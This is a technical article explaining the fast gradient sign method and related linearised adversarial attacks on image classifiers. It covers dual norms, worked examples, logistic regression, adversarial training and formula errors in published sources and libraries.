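# Adversarial perturbations from a linear approximation of the loss: the fast gradient sign method and its alternatives

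## Adversarial perturbations and the problem the attacker solves

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, give the wrong answer. With images, an attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixel values, and the result, called an adversarial example, looks like the original to a person. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) and is reprinted in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time, correctly labelled a photograph as a panda. When each pixel value was shifted by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, the network labelled the photograph as a gibbon with high confidence.

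Finding such a pattern is an optimisation problem over hundreds or thousands of pixel values. The attacker can approximate a solution with little computation by treating the classifier's loss (a number that measures how wrong its answer is) as if it changed linearly with the pixels near the picture, then taking the best step under this approximation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the gibbon, is the version of this attack that limits the change to each pixel.

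### From pixels to a loss

Write the picture as x, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. A greyscale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, has 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784; a colour image has three numbers per pixel. The network, with its weights θ, turns x into one real-valued score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_C for C classes. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

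p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the largest logit.

Let y be the true class. The cross-entropy loss is L = −ln p_y, which is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on y and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Suppose a three-class network gives the logits 2, 1 and 0, and the true class has logit 2. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the loss is −ln 0.665 ≈ 0.41.

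An attacker who raises the loss L is using it as a convenient substitute for the classification error. A high loss usually comes with a wrong label, but not always. If L is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability, so the label must be right. If L is above ln C (2.30 for ten classes), the true class has a probability below 1/C, so another class has a higher one and the label must be wrong. Between those values, the label can be right or wrong. For example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the true class first, give a correct label at a loss of 0.92, while 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a wrong one at a loss of only 0.80.

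### Two gradients of one loss

The loss depends on both the weights θ and the input x. Training uses the gradient with respect to θ to adjust the weights and lower the loss, while the picture stays fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to x to change the picture and raise the loss. This input gradient, g, has one entry per pixel value, and g_i is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel value i increases. Backpropagation, which computes the weight gradient in training, can also compute g with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

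For cross-entropy, g has a simple composition. The derivative of L with respect to a logit is p_k for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the true one. In the three-class example that makes −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, and by the chain rule

g = −0.335 ∇z₁ + 0.245 ∇z₂ + 0.090 ∇z₃

where ∇z_k is the gradient of the k-th logit with respect to the pixels. So g_i is positive when brightening pixel i hurts the true class's score or helps its rivals, on balance, and the likelier rival counts for more.

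In the original paper, Goodfellow and colleagues write that they linearise the cost "around the current value of θ", but their formula takes the gradient with respect to x. The formula is correct, since the attack does not change the weights, but the wording can mislead someone implementing the attack from the paper.

### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation, δ, is what the attacker adds, so the network receives x + δ. "Small" needs a definition, and the literature takes it from norms, which are ways of boiling a list of numbers down to one size. Three of them matter here:

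- the ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels;
- the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of their squares;
- the max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel.

They disagree about which change is large. Take three ways to alter one MNIST digit:

| Change to a 28 × 28 image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | max |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
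| A 4 × 4 patch, each pixel by 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All 784 pixels, each by 0.1 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The single white pixel is the largest of the three changes under the max norm but the smallest under the other two, so a perturbation size such as 0.1 can't be interpreted without knowing which norm was used.

The norm also affects how the altered image looks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) write that attacks under an ℓ1 limit change few pixels heavily, leaving salt-and-pepper specks, while attacks under ℓ2 and max-norm limits change the whole image slightly. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also measure a perturbation by the number of pixels it changes, which they call the L₀ distance.

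Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by the limited precision of images. An 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to a perturbation whose entries are all smaller than that. This argument holds only for very small perturbations. None of these norms tracks human vision closely. A digit shifted sideways by one pixel reads the same, yet some pixels along its edges may go from black to white, which gives a max norm of 1. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

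### Two forms of the attacker's problem

An attacker can fix the size of the change and ask for the most damage, or fix the damage and ask for the smallest change. The fixed-budget problem is

maximise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

where ε is the budget, the largest size that the perturbation may have in the stated norm, and the last condition keeps every pixel in its legal range. The minimal-norm problem is

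minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Both problems have a targeted version, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, calls the two problems FixedBudget and MinNorm. It defines the loss to be large when the classifier is right, so the attacker minimises it. Copying a step from one convention into code written for the other reverses the attack.

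All six symbols are now in place. Papers vary in their letters:

| Symbol | Meaning | Also written |
|---|---|---|
| x | the unaltered input | |
| y | its true label | |
| δ | the perturbation | η, r, x′ − x |
| ε | the budget, in a stated norm | d_max |
| L | the training loss; L(x) is short for its value at x with label y and fixed weights | J |
| g | the gradient of L with respect to the input, taken at x | ∇ₓL, ∇ₓJ |

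The fixed-budget problem also sits inside a larger one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define robust training as the search for weights θ that minimise the average of the attacker's maximum:

minimise over θ the average, over pairs (x, y), of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation for one image with θ fixed, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. On this view, FGSM is a one-step attempt at the inner maximisation.

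The results of a minimal-norm attack are easy to convert to robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under a given attack and budget ε. Suppose the attack finds perturbations of max norm 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20 on five test images, where the 0 belongs to an image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Accuracy is 80% at ε = 0 and falls to 40% at ε = 0.03, because three of the five perturbations are within that budget. Repeating the count for every ε gives a curve of accuracy against budget. A fixed-budget attack run at ε = 0.03 gives one point on such a curve. Cinà and colleagues object to evaluations that stop there, because one point is not enough to tell whether the attack starts to succeed at larger budgets or is broken.

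Biggio and Roli, by contrast, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that the smallest perturbation shows how sensitive a network is, but a real adversary who may change the input by up to ε will use the whole allowance to make the error as confident as possible. An image that only just crosses the decision boundary may cross back after a slight adjustment to the classifier. They recommend running confident attacks at a series of budgets, which also produces a curve, so the remaining disagreement is about what the attacker should do with leftover budget.

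Whichever problem the attacker solves, the result gives only an upper bound on robustness. A δ that works proves that the network is vulnerable at that size, but when a search fails, a better one might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy can therefore overestimate the true value but not underestimate it. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with a mathematical proof that no damaging δ exists, which would give a lower bound but is much harder to get.

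### What the attacker can see

Computing g requires the network's architecture and weights, and an attack with that access is called a white-box attack. An attacker without it can train another network or use an existing one, compute δ there, and add it to the target network's input image. This method, called transfer, works because a perturbation that fools one model often fools others. Some attackers instead query the target and learn from its outputs. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability under separate headings.

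How much less effective an attack becomes when transferred depends on the models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files through a stand-in classifier, which they trained on 100 samples labelled by the target. The plain version of their attack evaded detection only slightly less often than it did with full knowledge of the target. Mądry and colleagues found a wider gap on networks they had trained to resist attack. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks, so the transfer figure alone would have overstated its robustness by about 18 points.

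### From L-BFGS to a single gradient

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers were fooling linear spam filters with a few chosen words by 2004. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues posed the fixed-budget problem for nonlinear classifiers. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score to alter a handwritten "3" until it was classified as a "7".

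Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon in a different way. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to see what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change the label the network gave it. They expected visible changes to the background or to the structure of the object, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible.

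Their problem was a targeted minimal-norm problem in ℓ2: find the smallest δ that gives x + δ a chosen label t. The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. They replaced it by a penalty and solved

minimise c‖δ‖₂² + L_t(x + δ), subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

where L_t is the loss computed as if t were the correct label. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. With a large c the perturbation stays small but may leave the label alone; with a small c the label changes, at the price of a bigger perturbation. An outer search over c looks for the value that gives the nearest picture with label t. For each value, an optimiser called box-constrained L-BFGS does the minimisation. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, and the "box" is the legal pixel range. The procedure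 would be exact for a convex loss, one with no separate valleys for the search to get stuck in. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the answer is an approximation to the smallest perturbation.

That paper measures the size of a perturbation by its "distortion", the root mean square change per pixel, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by √d. An MNIST digit has d = 784 pixels and √784 = 28, so a distortion of 0.1 is an ℓ2 norm of 2.8.

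The attack is slow because it runs one loop inside another. For example, if the search tries ten values of c and the optimiser needs a hundred gradients for each, one picture requires a thousand gradients. That is acceptable for a demonstration, but it was too slow for adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data and has to make new ones as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues say this is why nobody had been able to use adversarial training in practice. Their replacement computes g once and sets δ = ε sign(g).

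FGSM differs from L-BFGS in its objective as well as its speed. L-BFGS, as Szegedy and colleagues used it, looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, while FGSM uses a perturbation of fixed max-norm size. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find minimal perturbations. A finding that L-BFGS produces smaller ℓ2 perturbations than FGSM therefore follows largely from what each method optimises.

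FGSM is one of several related attacks. It needs little computation because it linearises the loss as L(x) + g·δ, and the same approximation can be used with a limit on δ in any norm. A Euclidean limit gives a step along g itself, the ℓ2 gradient step. Linearising the gap between the true class and the other classes gives different attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues also mention variants, such as rotating x by a small angle in the direction of the gradient. A comparison with FGSM is therefore a comparison with the max-norm attack, and the same ε permits perturbations of different sizes under the max norm and the Euclidean norm. On an MNIST digit with no zero entries in g, and before clipping to the legal pixel range, FGSM at ε = 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2.8, 28 times as far as an ℓ2 gradient step at ε = 0.1.

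## Deriving the perturbation from a linear approximation of the loss

Close to the picture x, the loss behaves almost like a sloping plane. Its first-order Taylor expansion is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g·δ is the sum g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d, each pixel's slope times its change. The right-hand side is the linearised loss. L(x) stays the same whatever δ the attacker picks, so the fixed-budget problem shrinks to

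maximise g·δ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

if the attacker leaves the legal pixel range aside for the moment. The solution is a formula, so the attacker doesn't have to search. It is exact for the linearised loss only: Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, warn that for a δ of finite size the neglected terms can outweigh g·δ, although the first-order term dominated in their experiments.

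### The largest gain that a budget allows

Set δ = εv, where v has norm at most 1. The gain is then ε(g·v), and ε no longer affects which v is best. The dual norm of g, written ‖g‖*, is by definition the largest value of g·v over all v of norm at most 1. Hence

largest gain = ε‖g‖*

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) proves the result in these two steps. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) applies it to pairs of images. At the same ε, the predicted rise in loss is larger for the image whose gradient has the larger dual norm. Both papers write the loss after the attack as equal to L(x) + ε‖g‖*, but this equality is right only for the linearised loss.

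To compute ‖g‖*, the attacker needs Hölder's inequality. Define the ℓp norm as ‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). This is the ℓ1 norm at p = 1, the ℓ2 norm at p = 2 and the max norm in the limit of infinite p. Then

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

No δ within the budget can therefore increase the linearized loss by more than ε‖g‖_q. For each p, some δ reaches this bound, so the ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ1 and max norms are duals of each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

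Under a max-norm constraint, the gain is a sum over all the pixels because every pixel can change by the full ε at once. An ℓ1 constraint limits the total change across the image, so the attacker gains most by concentrating that change where the slope is steepest.

### The best step under each norm

Under a max-norm budget, each δ_i can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do. The problem splits into d separate ones, each of which is to make g_iδ_i as large as possible. The answer is ε where g_i is positive and −ε where it is negative, so

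δ = ε sign(g), with a gain of ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

This is FGSM. Where g_i = 0, the pixel has no effect on the linearised loss, so every allowed value is equally good. The usual sign function returns 0 there, which leaves the pixel unchanged.

Under an ℓ2 budget, write g·δ = ‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when δ points along g, so

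δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂

Under an ℓ1 budget, g·δ is at most the largest |g_i| times the total change ‖δ‖₁. The attacker reaches that bound by spending the whole budget on the pixel k where |g_k| is largest:

δ_k = ε sign(g_k) and every other entry 0, with a gain of ε‖g‖∞

If several pixels tie for the largest slope, any split of ε among them works equally well, as long as each change has the right sign.

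Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, derive all these steps from one formula. Hölder's inequality becomes an equality when each |δ_i|^p is proportional to |g_i|^q. With the signs of g and a total size of ε, that condition gives

δ_i = ε sign(g_i) (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

At q = 1 the exponent is zero, so the magnitudes drop out and only the signs remain, as in FGSM. At q = 2 the formula gives the ℓ2 gradient step. As q grows, every entry below the largest shrinks towards zero, which leaves the ℓ1 step with ties shared equally. The formula needs a non-zero gradient, because no direction is better than another when the linearised loss is flat. The Python library scio implements the general formula in its function *fgm_direction*.

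### A four-coordinate example

Suppose the loss gradient at an input with four coordinates is g = (3, −4, 2, 1), and let ε = 0.1. Then ‖g‖₁ = 10, ‖g‖₂ = √30 ≈ 5.48 and ‖g‖∞ = 4.

| Norm with a budget of 0.1 | Best δ | Dual norm of g | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 10 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | (0.055, −0.073, 0.037, 0.018) | 5.48 | 0.548 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.4 |

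FGSM moves the last coordinate, where the slope is 1, as far as the second, where the slope is −4. The ℓ2 gradient step moves the last coordinate a quarter as far as the second. FGSM's δ has a Euclidean length of 0.2, twice the ℓ2 budget, so its gain of 1.0 does not make it the stronger attack.

Programmers most easily get the ℓ1 step wrong, because dividing g by its ℓ1 norm looks like the natural counterpart of the ℓ2 step. GitHub user ego-thales reported this mistake in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library of attacks and defences, in *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1*. The vector εg/‖g‖₁ has an ℓ1 norm of ε, but it spreads the perturbation over coordinates with small gradients as well as large ones. Its gain is ε‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁, which is 0.3 in the example where 0.4 is possible. (The report leaves out the square.) The release notes for Trusted-AI's *ART 1.18.0*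 list a fix to the scaling of gradients in the library's PGD attacks for norms other than ℓ2 and the max norm. An old version of CleverHans, another attack library, also divides by ‖·‖₁ in one of its iterative attacks.

The correct ℓ1 step changes only one coordinate. According to the documentation of CleverHans' *attacks module*, this is too sparse for an attack that takes many steps, and the library offers a variant that changes every coordinate whose slope exceeds a chosen percentile.

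### Why small changes add up

If the attacker chose the four signs in the max-norm step by tossing coins, the average gain would be zero and its typical size (the root mean square) would be 0.548. Taking the signs from g selects the one pattern out of sixteen that gains 1.0. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, adversarial noise differs from random noise because the contributions of the coordinates add up instead of cancelling. The advantage grows with the size of the input. If all d slopes have the same magnitude m, FGSM gains εmd, while random signs typically gain or lose εm√d. The ratio is √d, which is 28 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels.

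Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. They considered a linear score w·x with d weights of average magnitude m. A perturbation that changes each input by at most ε can shift the score by up to εmd, so the shift can grow linearly with d. Many imperceptible changes can therefore add up to a large one, even in a linear model.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the shift's growth rate from d to √d. Designers usually initialise weights with variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals keep their scale from layer to layer. The average magnitude m then shrinks like 1/√d, and the shift grows like √d. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. At the same ε, the linear rule predicts a shift 192 times as large, and the corrected rule predicts one about 14 times as large.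 They prove the √d rate for many standard architectures at initialisation. In their experiments, the dependence on d persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but weakened and eventually vanished under stronger regularisation.

### The algorithm and its cost

To run FGSM on one image, the attacker carries out five operations:

1. Forward pass: feed x through the network, with gradient tracking switched on for the input, and read off the logits.
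2. Loss: compute L from the logits and the label y.
3. Backward pass: backpropagate from L to the input, which gives g.
4. Step: set δ = ε sign(g), or use the formula for another norm.
5. Clip: in x + δ, replace any value below 0 by 0 and any value above 1 by 1.

Villalba's (2020) implementation from Johns Hopkins University, *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.fgsm_attack*, follows this order and clears the network's stored gradients just before the backward pass. In such software, backpropagation to the input usually stores gradients for the weights too. The attack doesn't use these gradients, but a training loop that contains the attack must clear them before it updates the weights, or they will distort the update.

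The attack takes one forward and one backward pass, since the step and the clipping are simple arithmetic on d numbers. Checking whether the label has changed takes one more forward pass. The attack needs so little computation because it differentiates a single number, the loss. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) also tried an attack that needs the gradient of every class's output, which they said takes K times as much computation as the loss gradient for K classes, so they used only the loss-based attack during training.

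Under a max-norm budget, the step is still optimal after clipping. The legal range only narrows the interval for each pixel, and the pixels remain independent of one another, so the clipped δ maximises the linearised loss under both constraints. For example, a white pixel with a positive slope can't get any brighter, but no other pixel could have used its allowance.

### Formulas that omit or reverse the sign

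Some descriptions of FGSM give the formula for a different attack. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) correctly describes the expansion as one around the input, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues describe it as one around the weights θ. But the report's formula is x + εg, without the sign function, so ε scales the gradient instead of limiting the change to each coordinate. In the four-coordinate example, δ would be (0.3, −0.4, 0.2, 0.1), and its largest change would be four times the max-norm limit of 0.1. The library's source code describes the attack correctly, using "Fast Gradient Sign Method" only for the max-norm version and "Fast Gradient Method" for the extension to other norms.

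On real networks, omitting the sign function more often makes the attack too weak. *The Moat for AI*, a tutorial by the security research community AI Village, reports input gradients with ℓ2 norms between 0.003 and 0.000002 on images of 3,072 values. With ε = 0.1, the raw-gradient step would change no pixel by more than 0.0003. This is less than a tenth of the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, so saving the result as an 8-bit file would restore the original image. In AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, dividing the gradient by its ℓ2 norm made the attack succeed far more often. Taking the sign or dividing by the norm also stops the batch size from affecting the step. If the software averages the loss over 100 images, each image's gradient is 100 times smaller than it would be for that image alone, which changes the raw-gradient step but neither FGSM nor the ℓ2 gradient step.

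Sign errors are common too. Huang and colleagues want to lower the probability of the true class, but their printed steps follow the gradient of that probability, which would raise it. The steps need a minus sign, and the ℓ1 step also lacks the sign of the chosen coordinate. In the Purdue University lecture slides *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, Chan (2020) correctly derives the step for a linear classifier. When he applies the result to a general loss, one slide has a stray minus sign inside the sign function, but the next has the correct formula.

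A programmer can catch all of these errors by computing g·δ before clipping and checking that it matches ε‖g‖*. A reversed step gives a negative value, and the faulty ℓ1 step gives one that is too small. In the example, the raw-gradient step gives 3.0, which must mean it exceeded the budget, since no step within the budget can give more than 1.0.

### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

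For one family of classifiers, FGSM finds the true worst case and not just the worst case of an approximation. Binary logistic regression has a weight vector w, a bias b and labels y that are either 1 or −1. It assigns the label 1 a probability of σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its cross-entropy loss is

L = ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + e^z)

The function ζ, known as softplus, rises everywhere, with slope σ(z). By the chain rule

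g = −y σ(−y(w·x + b)) w

The factor σ(…) is always positive, so sign(g) = −y sign(w), and FGSM uses δ = −εy sign(w). This changes the score w·x + b by −εy‖w‖₁. Inside ζ, the change gets multiplied by −y, and since y² = 1 the result is a loss of

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

No other δ within the budget increases the loss more. Because ζ is increasing, maximising the loss means maximising −y(w·δ), which is linear in δ and, by Hölder's inequality, at most ε‖w‖₁. The same argument works for every norm, with the dual norm of w in place of ‖w‖₁. If clipping shortens the step, the step is still the best available, but the loss is lower than it would be without clipping.

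For logistic regression, the FGSM step maximises the true loss within the ε bound, but the linear approximation underestimates how much the loss rises. With w = (3, −4, 2, 1), y = 1, a score of 2 and ε = 0.1, the loss before the attack is ζ(−2) ≈ 0.127. FGSM lowers the score by 1.0, which raises the loss to ζ(−1) ≈ 0.313, a gain of 0.186. The linear approximation gives a gain of only 0.119 because ζ curves upwards, so its tangent at the starting point lies below it.

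Goodfellow and colleagues tested this case on MNIST by training a logistic regression to tell threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of those perturbed by FGSM at ε = 0.25. FGSM is exact for this model, so no max-norm attack with the same ε could be stronger. This exactness does not extend to softmax regression with three or more classes, even though that model's logits are also linear. Its g is a weighted combination of several weight vectors, the combination changes with the input, and a single δ usually can't align with all of them.

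In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues give the worst-case loss as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct only for y = 1. The bias has the right sign, since multiplying out gives −yb, as in the derivation above, but y also multiplies the penalty ε‖w‖₁. For y = −1, the printed formula therefore subtracts the penalty, so the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. For example, with y = −1, a score of −2 and ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the loss is 0.127 before the attack and should rise to ζ(1 − 2) ≈ 0.313, but the printed formula gives ζ(−3) ≈ 0.049. The paper's remark that the sign of the gradient is −sign(w) also holds only for y = 1.

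### How the penalty differs from weight decay

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 weight decay, a standard way to keep a model's weights small. Weight decay adds the penalty to the loss, while training on worst-case perturbations puts it inside ζ:

- weight decay minimises the average of ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁;
- adversarial training minimises the average of ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

The margin M = y(w·x + b) is positive when the model classifies an example correctly and large when it does so confidently. If ‖w‖₁ grows while M stays fixed, weight decay raises the training loss at the constant rate λ. The adversarial loss rises at the rate εσ(ε‖w‖₁ − M), which depends on the example. With ε‖w‖₁ = 1, that rate is 0.27ε at a margin of 2 and only about 0.0001ε at a margin of 10. It is almost ε at a margin of −5, where the model is badly wrong.

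The adversarial penalty can fade once the model is confident enough, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues add that the fading is not guaranteed, because a model too weak to fit its data never reaches large margins, and adversarial training makes it fit even worse. They call weight decay more pessimistic than adversarial training because ζ never rises faster than its argument, so ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − M) is at most ζ(−M) + ε‖w‖₁. Weight decay with λ = ε therefore adds at least as much to the loss as the worst-case perturbation does, and far more on confident examples.

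Goodfellow et al. argue that weight decay overestimates the damage from adversarial perturbations more in softmax regression than in binary logistic regression, because it treats each class's output as if the attacker could perturb it independently. They argue that the overestimate is larger still in networks with several layers. Their experiments on MNIST are consistent with this. Maxout networks trained well on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. When ℓ1 weight decay was applied to the first layer instead, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that ε, was large enough to stall training at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but gave no regularization benefit.

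For a deep network, adversarial training corresponds more closely to a penalty on the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples amounts to adding (ε/2)‖g‖₁ to the loss. With ℓ2 gradient steps the term becomes (ε/2)‖g‖₂, which they identify with double backpropagation, a regularisation method from 1991. In logistic regression ‖g‖₁ equals σ(−M)‖w‖₁, so this penalty also shrinks as the margin grows.

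## Choosing what to linearise: the loss or the gap between two classes

FGSM takes the best step for raising the loss, but the attacker wants a wrong label, which requires a rival class to score higher than the true one. An attacker can therefore linearise the gap in score between the true class and each rival, then step towards the rival that needs the smallest perturbation to close it. Huang and colleagues proposed this linearised-margin attack in 2015 and found it more effective than FGSM. However, the two attacks differed in both the quantity linearised and the norm that shapes the step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

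### The distance to each rival

Take a network with K classes and softmax probabilities p₁ to p_K. For a rival class j, let v_j = ∇p_j − ∇p_y, where both gradients are with respect to the pixels. To first order, a perturbation δ shrinks the gap p_y − p_j by v_j·δ, so the rival draws level when v_j·δ = p_y − p_j. Hölder's inequality limits v_j·δ to ‖v_j‖* ‖δ‖, so the smallest perturbation that closes the gap has size

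D_j = (p_y − p_j) / ‖∇p_j − ∇p_y‖*

The perturbation follows from the formulas for the loss, with v_j in place of g and D_j in place of ε. Under the max norm, for example, δ = D_j sign(v_j). The ℓ1 formula that Huang and colleagues print for this attack omits the sign of the change and has an undefined constant c where p_y − p_j should be.

Huang and colleagues compute D_j for each rival class and keep the smallest. Their printed loop includes the true class, for which the formula gives 0/0, so an implementation has to skip it. In the linearised model, no shorter perturbation can make any rival's score equal the true class's, so the smallest D_j is the distance to the nearest wrong label. The label after the step may not be j, because a third class may score higher than both, but it will still be wrong.

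The nearest rival can depend on the norm. Suppose two rivals trail by the same amount, the first with v = (3, 0, 0, 0) and the second with v = (1, 1, 1, 1). Under ℓ2 the dual norms are 3 and 2, so the first rival is nearer. Under the max norm they are 3 and 4, so the second is nearer.

This solves a minimal-norm problem, and DeepFool, a later attack, repeats a similar step until the label changes. For a fixed budget, Huang and colleagues keep the direction and rescale the step to size ε. They do this even when ε is too small to reach the rival class, reasoning that this is arguably the most damaging direction.

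### Why two classes give only one direction

For comparison, Huang and colleagues also linearise the probability of the true class. With the sign corrected, the steps that lower p_y fastest are

δ = −ε ∇p_y/‖∇p_y‖₂ under ℓ2, and δ = −ε sign(∇p_y) under the max norm

These are the ℓ2 gradient step and FGSM. Cross-entropy is L = −ln p_y, so its gradient is g = −∇p_y/p_y. Dividing by the positive number p_y changes neither the direction of a vector nor the signs of its entries. Any other loss that depends only on p_y and falls as p_y rises, such as 1 − p_y, therefore gives the same result for every single-step attack.

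With two classes, the margin attack gives this direction too. The other class has probability p_j = 1 − p_y, so v_j = −2∇p_y = 2p_y g, a positive multiple of g. Linearising the loss and linearising the gap can give different steps only with three or more classes.

### Why three classes can give several

Let u_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_y, the direction in which rival k gains on the true class in logits. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the formula for the loss gradient rearranges to

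g = Σ p_k u_k, summed over all the rivals k

The loss gradient is thus a blend of the directions towards all the rivals, weighted by their probabilities. The margin direction is a different blend:

v_j = (p_y − p_j) g + p_j u_j

When the network is almost certain of the true class, rival j's weight relative to the other rivals is about twice as large in v_j as in g. At the boundary, where p_y = p_j, the first term vanishes and only rival j remains. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent identity. The two attacks nearly coincide when one rival holds most of the remaining probability, because g already points towards that rival.

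The two choices differ most when several rival classes are equally likely and pull in different directions. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) construct such a case in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The input is x = (0, −1), and the three logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, which equal 1, 0 and 0 there. The first class is the true one, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The directions towards the two rivals are (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Their first coordinates cancel in the loss gradient g, which is (0, 0.42), so a step along g goes midway between the two directions.

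| Quantity linearised | δ | Logits afterwards | Loss afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | (0, 0.80) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | right |
| Probability gap to class 3 | (0.40, 0.69) | 0.31, −0.40, 0.40 | 0.95 | wrong |
| Logit gap to class 3 | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | wrong |

Only the step that raises the loss most fails to change the label. More steps would not help, since (0, 0.8) is the true maximum of the cross-entropy within the ℓ2 budget and not just the maximum of its linear approximation. The nearest boundary is 0.71 away, but the attacker has to travel 1.0 along g to reach it. FGSM with a max-norm budget of 0.8 also fails, but because the loss has zero slope in the first coordinate, so the sign function leaves that coordinate unchanged. Within this max-norm budget, the true maximum of the loss, at (0.8, 0.8) or (−0.8, 0.8), does change the label.

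A symmetric case gives some idea of how much longer the step becomes with more classes. Suppose the K logit gradients are orthogonal and equal in length, and the rivals are equally likely. An ℓ2 step along g then has to be √(2(K − 1)/K) times as long as a step straight towards one rival. That is 15% longer for three classes and 34% longer for ten. In a real network, one rival is usually more likely than the others, which makes the difference smaller.

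### Linearising probabilities or logits

Many later attacks linearise the gap in logits, z_y − z_j, instead of the gap in probabilities. Both gaps have the same sign. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) states that the logit gap is positive exactly when the network classifies the input correctly, if ties count as errors. Cross-entropy has no single threshold that separates correct from incorrect classifications.

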